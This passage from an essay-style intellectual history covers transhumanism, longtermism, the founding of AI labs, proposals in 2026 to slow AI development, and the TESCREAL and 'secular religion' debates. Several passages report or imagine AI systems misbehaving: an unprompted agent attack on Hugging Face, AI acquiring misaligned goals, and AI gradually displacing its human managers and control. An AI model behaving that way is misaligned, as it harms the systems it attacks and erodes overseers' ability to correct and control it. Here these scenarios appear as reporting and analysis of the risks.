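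But Ord had already written *The Reversal Test* with Bostrom and worked at his institute, which later shared offices with the effective altruists. Nick Beckstead, who was active in the movement, built on "Astronomical Waste" in his 2013 thesis on the importance of shaping the far future, and later worked at Bostrom's institute. Bostrom presented the argument at the movement's conference in San Francisco (EA Global, *Nick Bostrom*, 2015). In 2018 Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, granted the institute about £13 million. By then MacAskill and others were using "longtermism" for the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority today. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that longtermists usually use the phrase for the value lost through extinction, although Bostrom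 coined it for the value lost through delayed technological development.

Longtermists can also cite predecessors who had nothing to do with transhumanism. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that nuclear war threatened some 500 trillion people yet to be born, assuming that the population stayed the same and humanity lasted ten million years. The next year the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99 per cent, because nearly all of civilization may still lie ahead. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) traces the concern with extinction to the nuclear age. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill estimates that there will be 80 trillion more people if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species at its present numbers. Gregory Lewis argued in 2018 that preventing extinction is worth the money even if only people already alive count.

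These arguments show that longtermism doesn't need simulated minds or endless life. They don't refute the historical connection, which is evident from joint papers, shared offices and grants. Moral philosophers would probably have defended future generations without Bostrom, but he and Yudkowsky did much to persuade them that AI was the main threat.

### How the laboratories began

The laboratories also have well-documented ties to the Singularity Institute. Legg had worked for Goertzel, and his thesis on superintelligent machines won a prize from the institute's Canadian branch. In 2010 he and Demis Hassabis, who were founding DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, spoke at the Singularity Summit and used the trip to meet Thiel. Thiel's fund became an early investor in DeepMind, and Tallinn also invested. Google bought the company in 2014.

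In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which both Elon Musk and Sam Altman recommended. They founded OpenAI with several others in December 2015, partly because they did not trust Google to develop superintelligent AI alone. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He was partly teasing a critic, but his claim about DeepMind's funding fits the other evidence. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Tallinn led its first round of funding.

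This helps explain what the founders wanted to build and why they worried about it, but it explains little about how they built it. The neural networks came out of decades of academic research, and Google and Microsoft paid for most of the computers. The evidence for older influences is much weaker than a meeting that led to an investment. Fisher and Severini cite the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn, who found strong resemblances between Teilhard de Chardin and believers in the singularity, but only a possible historical link.

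### Promises of a good future

In "Machines of Loving Grace", an October 2024 essay, Amodei predicted that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thought it might defeat most diseases and double the human lifespan. Condorcet had hoped for much the same from medicine. Amodei rejected the idea that a singularity would transform the world in days, because experiments take time and living things are hard to predict. He also disliked hearing people in his industry talk like prophets leading others to salvation.

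Altman kept the word "singularity" but made it sound much less alarming. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) claimed that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, which Vinge had used as a comparison for a future nobody could see into. Altman nevertheless predicted what would arrive in each of the next few years. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes him saying that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and "the merge happens slowly". This matches Kurzweil, who expected smooth exponential progress and hoped humans would merge with machines, rather than Vinge, who expected a sudden break.

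The essay pleased neither side completely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for writing it but objected that things would clearly not be fine by default. The newsletter review *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* welcomed economic growth but warned that Altman was not a disinterested observer. The newsletter calls its readers "Up Wingers", FM-2030's name for people who shared his hopes.

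In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asked what would give people purpose if everything went well and machines could do any task better than they could. Even the hobbies, exercise and child-rearing that many people expect to fill their free time would lose some of their point if a pill kept everyone fit and a robot were a better parent. Bostrom thought people might still value pleasure, beauty and tradition, and pursue goals they set for themselves, much as players try to win a game. William Morris had similarly complained that Edward Bellamy's utopia undervalued work. His solution was to give people useful things to make, but in Bostrom's utopia there is no useful work left for people to do.

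### Accelerationists and abolitionists

The physicist Guillaume Verdon and a few anonymous writers started "effective accelerationism", a name that mocks effective altruism, online in 2022. They argued that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy, and that people should therefore speed up technology and let intelligence spread, whether or not it remains biological. Their argument faces the same objection as Julian Huxley's, that a tendency in nature doesn't give anyone a duty to help it along.

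The investor Marc Andreessen gave similar views a wider audience in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), which named Hayek, Marinetti, Julian Simon, Stewart Brand and Kurzweil among the movement's "patron saints". He argued that slowing AI would lead to preventable deaths, which he called a form of murder. This applies the argument against delay in "Astronomical Waste" to people now living, but Andreessen dismissed existential risk as part of a campaign to demoralize society. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) quotes his belief that there is no "material problem" that more technology cannot solve. Pérez-Urbina analysed 14 texts by AI executives and found that their views varied widely and became more polarized after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He also found that executives often admitted a risk and then proposed more technology as the answer. His scores depend on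 how he coded each sentence, and they don't measure whether any of the proposed answers would work.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who was then MIRI's president, made the opposite case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They argued that engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until it performs well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, so it may acquire a goal that merely coincided with good performance. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, for example, but they invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. In their view, a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would use the Earth's resources to pursue them, and nobody would survive.

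They therefore called for a worldwide ban. Yudkowsky, who in 1999 had planned to evade regulation, wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He still accepts Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and hopes for a posthuman future, but he no longer wants to rush towards it and would first make human beings more intelligent.

### The turn to slower progress in 2026

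In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) criticized "doomerism", by which he meant the belief that disaster is inevitable or thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz called this a way of lowering the status of people more worried than Amodei. Mowshowitz has a point, since an argument that sounds religious can still be correct.

By September Amodei wanted to slow down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He still expected AI to cure most major diseases within five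 to ten years, and mentioned that his father had died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If we count only living people, as in the calculation above, a two-year delay would lead to at most about 120 million deaths, or 1.5 per cent of the population. The delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. The number of deaths would be lower in practice, because curing diseases would not prevent every death. Amodei added that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. Legg had similarly told Yudkowsky in 2008 that safety researchers need a real system to study.

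Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the proposal and that President Trump rejected it. Some readers saw the essay as marketing, and others thought it did far too little. Anthropic did file to sell shares to the public the next month (Parekh, *AI*, 2026), but a commercial motive doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

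In October, Altman described three possible endgames to his employees, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* reports the details secondhand. In the first, governments would create an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. In the second, the leading laboratories would join in one international organization, as physicists have done at CERN. In the third, which Altman called terrible, a single company would use self-improving AI to get so far ahead that it could "melt" everyone else's AI chips. Yudkowsky had aimed at something close to this in 1999, when he defined success as the existence of at least one superhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe.

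In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. He still considered a full stop neither possible nor desirable. Good had welcomed the intelligence explosion provided that people could control the machine, whereas Amodei asked legislators to prevent the explosion while allowing AI development to continue.

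OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay that gives only its author's views, warned that people might lose control without any single dramatic event. If a company's AI did research, negotiated contracts and invested money better than its staff, human managers would only slow it down, and competition would push the owners to remove them. If this happened everywhere, the economy might gradually stop serving people. The author thinks many people in the industry privately expect human primacy to end this way but seldom admit it.

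On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on superintelligence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future. The proposal contrasts with Max More's first principle, boundless expansion.

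Thresholds for AI models will be hard to set. OpenAI proposed to base them on several tests, mainly perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of eight, and a lower score is better. Language models already predict the next word better than people do, but people still surpass them at some other tasks. Perplexity can therefore be used to compare the strength of models, but it can't by itself measure how far a model has moved beyond human understanding or control.

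## What the cases share and whether they are a secular religion

Each of the ten movements described here, from Saint-Simon onward, hoped to end some great evil, mostly by technical means. Critics have often called them religions that repeated Christianity's promises without God. That charge fits some far better than others, because the movements disagreed about which evil mattered most, who would end it and whether success was certain.

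| Case | Evil to end | Means | Who acts | When | Who benefits | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellamy and the Technocrats | Poverty and waste | Planned production | The nation or its engineers | By 2000 (Bellamy), within years (Scott) | Every citizen | Shortages under the plan |
| Russian cosmists | Death (Fedorov), suffering (Tsiolkovsky) | Resurrection, spaceflight, selection | All humanity | No date | All the dead (Fedorov), the "best" people (Tsiolkovsky) | Death or suffering continues |
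| British scientists | Limits of body and heredity | Artificial wombs, surgery, breeding | Scientists and states | Decades to centuries | Mainly a chosen minority | People refuse the changes |
| Teilhard | Division and final death | Evolution drawn by God | Humanity and God | Far future | Minds that join the union | Humanity dies out or stays divided |
| O'Neill | Scarcity of land and energy | Colonies built from lunar material | Governments, then colonists | First colony by 1988 | Settlers and users of their power | Colonies cannot pay their way |
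| Cryonics | A member's own death | Cold storage and later repair | Members and providers | Whenever repair becomes possible | Members | Storage fails or the brain is beyond repair |
| Good and Vinge | Limits of human intelligence | Machines that design machines | Programmers, then machines | By 2000 (Good), 2005–2030 (Vinge) | Perhaps everyone, perhaps nobody | Progress stalls or people lose control |
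| Kurzweil | Ageing, scarcity, slow brains | Exponential technology | Inventors and markets | 2029 and 2045 | People who merge with machines | Growth levels off |
| Extropians and their successors | Ageing and fixed abilities | Enhancement by choice | Individuals, with state help for some | No agreed date | Those who want it and can get it | Treatments fail or stay out of reach |
| Longtermists and AI companies | Extinction and disease | Safe, powerful AI | Researchers, companies, governments | Years to decades | The living and future generations | Extinction or lasting loss of control |

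### Where the movements differ most

Anyone can check O'Neill's and Kurzweil's predictions against the years they named, but Fedorov, the cryonicists and the Extropians set no date, so they cannot be proved wrong by a given year.

The movements also differ in whether one person could benefit if everyone else refused to take part. A member of Alcor could, as could someone who took an anti-ageing drug, but Bellamy's economy and Teilhard's union of minds would both need other people to join. Superintelligent AI would be harder to refuse than any of these, since a few companies could build it and everyone else would have to live with the result.

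Bellamy, Gastev and the Technocrats wanted officials or engineers to direct the change, while More and Kurzweil trusted inventors and markets that nobody directs. The AI companies developed largely as More would have wished, with private money and rival founders. By late 2026, however, Amodei and Altman were asking for limits on what such companies may build.

Kurzweil and Teilhard thought a good outcome was almost certain, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky came to think people could easily lose everything. These beliefs affect what people do. The Technocrats were so confident that they never worked out how to gain power. Fear of extinction led Bostrom and Yudkowsky to spend years looking for ways to prevent it.

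### Two family histories

Bostrom begins his 2005 history with Gilgamesh, a Sumerian king who finds a life-giving herb at the bottom of the sea and loses it to a snake. He then discusses Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, who in 1486 imagined God telling man to shape himself as he preferred, and Benjamin Franklin, who wished he could lie in a cask of Madeira with a few friends and wake in a hundred years. Bostrom traces transhumanism to what he calls rational humanism, which relies on science and critical reason instead of revelation. He treats eugenics as a disaster that discredited any "centrally imposed vision" of a better world. He sets aside the line of thought from Teilhard to Tipler as an "eschatological version" of the singularity that has not caught on among transhumanists. His account of the years before the Second World War does not mention the Russian cosmists.

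Critics give Julian Huxley a much larger part. Bostrom introduces him as a distinguished biologist who ran UNESCO and helped found the World Wildlife Fund, but doesn't mention that he was president of the Eugenics Society. The theologian Oliver Dürr, writing for Seen & Unseen, calls Huxley the intellectual father of transhumanism. He quotes Huxley telling a symposium in 1962 that civilization was "becoming dysgenic", meaning that people's inherited traits were getting worse. Huxley had used the word "transhumanism" for eleven years by then, so he had not left eugenics behind when he adopted it.

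Documents or the testimony of those involved support these links between the cases:

- Bernal and Aldous Huxley both took up Haldane's artificial wombs.
- Julian Huxley introduced the English edition of Teilhard's book, and Tipler borrowed Teilhard's Omega Point.
- Vernadsky adopted the word "noosphere" from Teilhard and Le Roy.
- Henson and Drexler went from the L5 Society into cryonics, and many Extropians also came from the L5 movement.
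- Vinge drew on Good's argument and on Moravec's estimates of computing power.
- Yudkowsky read Vinge, argued on the Extropians' list and then helped found the Singularity Institute.
- Bostrom went from the World Transhumanist Association to the institute in Oxford where several longtermists worked.
- DeepMind's founders met Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Summit.

From the L5 Society onwards, these links form a single network of people who mostly knew one another. The earlier groups had fewer connections, and there is no good evidence that Fedorov influenced the British scientists. Anyone who accepts either family history therefore has to explain how ideas got from Huxley's generation to Max More, who says he introduced the term "transhumanism" independently of Huxley.

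Science fiction is the most likely route by which the British scientists' speculations reached later transhumanists. Olaf Stapledon used ideas like Haldane's and Bernal's, and Arthur C. Clarke acknowledged a large debt to Stapledon. Bostrom says that those who explored transhumanist themes after the war were mainly novelists, including Clarke. If he is right, later transhumanists could have inherited the speculations without reading the scientists' books. It is much less clear how far the scientists' views on who should have children also reached them.

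### Löwith, Blumenberg and Voegelin

The German philosopher Karl Löwith made the classic case for the charge of secular eschatology in *Meaning in History* (1949). He argued that the Greeks saw history as a cycle of rising and falling empires and did not look for a final purpose in it. Jews and Christians expected history to end in salvation, which gave earlier events meaning. In his view, Condorcet and Marx had given up Christianity but still assumed that history as a whole was moving towards fulfilment.

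Löwith found a clear example in the *Communist Manifesto*. He compared the proletariat to a chosen people, the final conflict to a last judgement, and the classless society to a kingdom of God without God. He thought believers in progress relied on a hope that only faith could justify.

Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966) that the two hopes have different structures. In Christian doctrine, God intervenes from outside history to end it, whereas progress happens within history, through steps like those people have already taken. To prove that one hope became the other, Löwith would have to identify something that passed from Christianity into the idea of progress, not just a similarity between them. Blumenberg traced the idea of progress to a more ordinary source, early modern science. Astronomers needed observations spanning more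 than a lifetime, so each generation added to the previous one's records and could expect the next to know more.

Blumenberg conceded that Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole was for, and that they kept asking after they stopped accepting its answer. Believers in progress then stretched a modest idea, that knowledge accumulates, to answer that question, which it couldn't settle. He called this "reoccupation".

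Condorcet illustrates both parts of Blumenberg's view. His argument that better medicine and food would lengthen life does not depend on theology. But if Malthus was right that Condorcet also wanted a substitute for the Christian promise of eternal life, his hope was a case of reoccupation too.

In *The New Science of Politics* (1952), the political philosopher Eric Voegelin blamed modern political movements on a revival of Gnosticism. He argued that Joachim of Fiore had moved the fulfilment of history from the next world into this one. In his account, later movements, from the Puritans to the Marxists and Nazis, tried to bring it about, each claiming the special knowledge needed to do so. This description fits Howard Scott, who thought his energy charts showed how to replace money and politics. But ancient Gnostics wanted to escape a world they thought beyond repair, while most of the ten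 movements wanted to rebuild it. Voegelin later thought he had overemphasized Gnosticism.

### Technology and AI as a religion

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that since the Middle Ages many Western Christians had hoped the useful arts would restore the powers Adam lost at the Fall. He has good evidence for Francis Bacon, who wrote that religion could repair man's loss of innocence and science his loss of dominion over nature.

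Noble extended the argument to spaceflight, citing devout NASA engineers and the Apollo 8 astronauts, who read from Genesis while orbiting the Moon. But the Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first man into orbit, apparently without religious inspiration. Noble's examples are therefore better evidence of how some Americans felt about spaceflight than of why anyone achieved it.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the writings of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found that both sets of writers felt alienated from the present world, expected a new one, and hoped to live there in purified bodies. He also thought these promises helped robotics and AI researchers win prestige and funding. The second claim is easier to check because there are records of grant applications and budgets.

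The British philosopher John Gray thinks people now look to science for what they once sought from religion and magic, an escape from death. His book *The Immortalization Commission* (2011) describes Leonid Krasin, a Bolshevik engineer who believed that science would one day resurrect great historical figures. After Lenin died, Krasin tried to preserve his body by freezing it. Krasin fits Gray's thesis very well, but Gray applies it so widely that it is hard to say what would count against it. Even ordinary medicine would be religious if the wish to cure disease were treated as a disguised wish for immortality.

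The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn studied at a Bible college, lost her faith and then became absorbed in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. She later recognized in it the promises she had given up, including a transformed body and a life without death, as she recounts in *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021). Her story is good evidence that Kurzweil's ideas can replace Christian ones in a person's life, but it doesn't show how Kurzweil arrived at them.

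### Testing the charge

A movement might count as a secular religion because it descends from a religion or because it works like one. Religious descent is easiest to show for Fedorov and Teilhard, but both were believing Christians, so their movements were not secular. Nobody has produced comparable evidence of it for Good, Vinge or Kurzweil.

To decide whether a movement works like a religion, it isn't enough to ask how large a change it predicts. Physicists in the 1950s warned that hydrogen bombs could destroy civilization, and they based this on the measured power of the bombs. Four features would make the comparison with millenarian religion convincing:

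- The promised change would remove nearly every serious evil.
- It would come soon.
- Something beyond people's choices would guarantee it.
- Believers would stay just as confident after their forecasts failed.

Of the secular cases, Kurzweil's comes closest to a secular religion. He expects technology to overcome ageing and scarcity within decades, and he argues that his law of accelerating returns holds whatever any particular inventor does. He graded his own forecasts generously and kept the dates of his later predictions. But he publishes curves that anyone can check and has bet money on one result, which believers in a prophecy seldom do.

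The young Yudkowsky's hopes also had the first two features. He lost his confidence before any forecast had failed. Critics who call his later warnings apocalyptic should credit him for that. The Technocrats expected the price system to collapse soon and on its own, but promised only shorter working hours and a fair share of goods.

The other cases fit less well. Bernal and Alcor's chief executive treated success as a gamble. O'Neill promised more land and energy at a stated cost, and his estimate turned out to be wrong. Amodei expects a great deal from AI but thinks people could still fail disastrously. Christians who believe salvation depends on conduct might say something similar, so this doesn't settle the question. But he also says better evidence about AI models should change how fast companies develop them, and a guaranteed salvation would not depend on such evidence.

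### Whether forecasters expect AI just in time to save them

A hope could be correct even if it came from Christianity. Richard Price, the minister who published Bayes's theorem in 1763, valued it partly because he thought it supported an argument for God's existence, but the theorem is true whether or not God exists. The origin of a belief matters more when a forecast rests mainly on the forecaster's judgement, because a wish may then explain the forecast better than the evidence does.

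In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* proposed that people predict that exciting technologies will arrive at the last moment when they could still benefit. He named this the Maes-Garreau law after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes had collected public predictions that people would move their minds into computers. Each forecaster reportedly gave the year he or she would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data.

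In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the law on forecasts of human-level AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which included a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, usually the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. For 55 predictions, he and Sotala could also estimate when the forecaster was likely to die.

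If the law held, most forecasts would cluster around that year. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, came within five years of it. This is not much more than chance would produce, since dates spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after would put about 17 per cent in the same window. *AI timeline predictions*, a post on the same data, counted 6 out of 37, or 16 per cent.

AI Impacts also tested the law by correlating people's ages with how long they predicted AI would take. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they turned eighty, a thirty-year-old would predict it in fifty years and a seventy-year-old in ten, and the correlation would be −1. In the data it was −0.017, or practically zero.

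Armstrong and Sotala did find signs of another habit, which was to predict AI in 16 to 25 years, as 34 of the 95 forecasts did. That is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important but too far off for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon. They also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical forecasts, but this was a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had misread a column recording how people reached their predictions, so Kurzweil, Moravec and Good appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, which does not affect the test of lifespans.

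Armstrong also found that 54 per cent of the forecasts by researchers working on AGI placed it 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers. Hope may have influenced the AGI researchers' forecasts, but people who already thought AGI was near also had more reason to work on it.

These results count against one form of wishful thinking but don't rule out others. An optimist might want AI as soon as possible, not merely within their lifetime. AI Impacts points out that human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from death, so the law might still hold for predictions about copying minds, as Maes originally claimed. The forecasts are also old, and most of the forecasters had far less evidence about AI than is available now.

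### The TESCREAL dispute

In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres added a charge of eugenics to the charge of secular religion. They used the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and cosmism mainly means Ben Goertzel's version.

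Torres explains in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the acronym started as a convenience, because listing all these ideologies after each person's name had become unmanageable. Bostrom alone had ties to most of them. Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and says longtermism combines its main themes into a single view of the future.

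Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first tried to control who had children, and the second, which they date from the 1990s, hoped to use genetic engineering and other technologies to change people within a generation. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists four things they say the seven ideologies share:

- roots in transhumanism, which first-wave eugenicists developed, and overlapping communities today;
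- expectations of both utopia and apocalypse;
- discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ;
- influence over AI through very rich supporters.

Gebru and Torres conclude that the effort to build AGI comes out of the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They also argue that nobody can properly test the safety of a system meant to do everything, and they would prefer systems built for defined tasks. This engineering argument doesn't depend on the historical one and deserves an answer.

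The historical argument is strongest on Huxley and on today's AI companies. Huxley was a eugenicist, and people from the transhumanist and rationalist communities helped to start or fund leading AI companies. There is also evidence of discriminatory attitudes. In 2023 Bostrom apologized for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s. But the link between Huxley and the later movement is weak, because later transhumanists seem to have learned little from him. AGI also doesn't change anyone's genes. Gebru connects it to eugenics through Goertzel, who wanted AGI to lead to beings beyond the human, but his motives don't show that everyone else working on AGI shares them.

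Torres says transhumanism is "uncontroversially" a version of eugenics, usually called liberal eugenics because parents would choose for themselves. Embryo selection does count as eugenics if the word means any attempt to improve inherited traits. But most people condemn eugenics mainly for its coercion and racism. Torres's better argument is that liberal eugenics would become coercive in practice, for example if parents had to enhance their children to keep up with others. This prediction needs evidence about what parents and governments would do.

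Brennan argues in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that the acronym is useful for describing shared assumptions but misleading as the name of an ideology. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech, but they are still separate parties. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen agree that AI will transform the world, but Yudkowsky wants to stop it and Andreessen wants to speed it up. An effective altruist can also worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

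Torres has called TESCREALism a secular religion that atheists invented to give their lives meaning. Brennan answers that atheists have openly looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in it. This is fair, but Torres also fears that people who expect a paradise may feel entitled to sacrifice those alive today. Brennan replies that effective altruists also fund things that help the living, such as malaria nets, and seldom act on their strangest thought experiments.

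Brennan also thinks the disagreement is really about facts. People who expect AI to threaten extinction within thirty years will worry about AI, while others will worry more about climate change. This explains much of the dispute, but "Astronomical Waste" also depends on the moral claim that it matters enormously whether future people come to exist. People who agree about every risk could still disagree about that claim. Brennan makes a stronger case against Torres's suggestion that people might have to stop technological innovation altogether. For most of history only half of all children reached fifteen, and 96 per cent do now.

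James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected from the left in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (2023). They shared some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms of technology billionaires but thought the bundle ignored the progressive wing of each philosophy. The French Transhumanist Association is a good example. Hughes and Sennesh criticized the acronym again on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). But their word "conspiracy" goes too far, because most of the connections are public and can be explained without a secret plan.

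Gebru and Torres had answers to several of these objections. In their paper, they grant that not everyone trying to build AGI holds the bundle's views. In Truthdig's discussion, Torres says that accelerationists and "doomers" want much the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That explains how Andreessen and Yudkowsky can belong to one bundle, but people who disagree about whether to build AGI at all can hardly share one programme for building it. Torres argues that these ideas deserve so much attention because their supporters have unusual power, as Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025) records.

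A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum used the same method against the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* gives them an acronym that covers 23 tendencies and traces their ideas to Catholic and royalist Anglican attacks on Calvinism. It cites no sources, and one reader asked whether it was satire. Even if it is, the post shows how easy it is to find an embarrassing intellectual ancestor for almost anyone by going back four centuries.

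### Becker, Thiel and the argument since 2025

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker based his case more on physics than on the ancestry of the ideas. He described an "ideology of technological salvation" among technology billionaires, which reduces every problem to a technical one, justifies their businesses and promises to overcome every limit, including death. But he argued that many of their plans would not work. He pointed out, for example, that Mars has dangerous radiation, poisonous soil and almost no air, and that Earth was more habitable even just after the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

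This is a strong objection to Mars as a refuge from asteroids, but a weaker one for an engineered virus, which could kill everybody on Earth and leave the planet habitable. Becker's objection to endless growth is harder to answer. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, the rate Bezos uses, people would need the entire output of the Milky Way in about 1,850 years. The galaxy is some 100,000 light years across, so they could not reach most of it by then. Becker was also sceptical about superintelligent AI, but physics supports him less here, and the recent evidence that AI speeds up AI research makes superintelligence harder to dismiss.

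*Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* objects on political grounds to the "up-wing" tradition that FM-2030 named. The tradition's supporters have long presented technology as a way to move past disputes between left and right. This is true of FM-2030, but transhumanists such as Hughes argued openly about who should pay for enhancement, a question that technology could hardly have settled.

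Peter Thiel, who had helped fund the Singularity Institute, applied the religious comparison to people who warn of catastrophe instead. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. According to journalists who obtained recordings, he said that a modern Antichrist would win power by constantly warning of catastrophe and promising safety, and would want to stop science. He gave Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples.

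Thiel is a Christian and openly used Christian eschatology, so his lectures are not an example of a secular religion. They do show that either side of the debate over AI can use the same doctrine, since Torres compares the builders of AI to believers in an apocalypse and Thiel compares their opponents to the Antichrist. Neither comparison shows how dangerous AI is. Thiel's political worry doesn't depend on the Antichrist. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would require inspectors and some means of forcing governments to comply, and an authority with those powers could abuse them.
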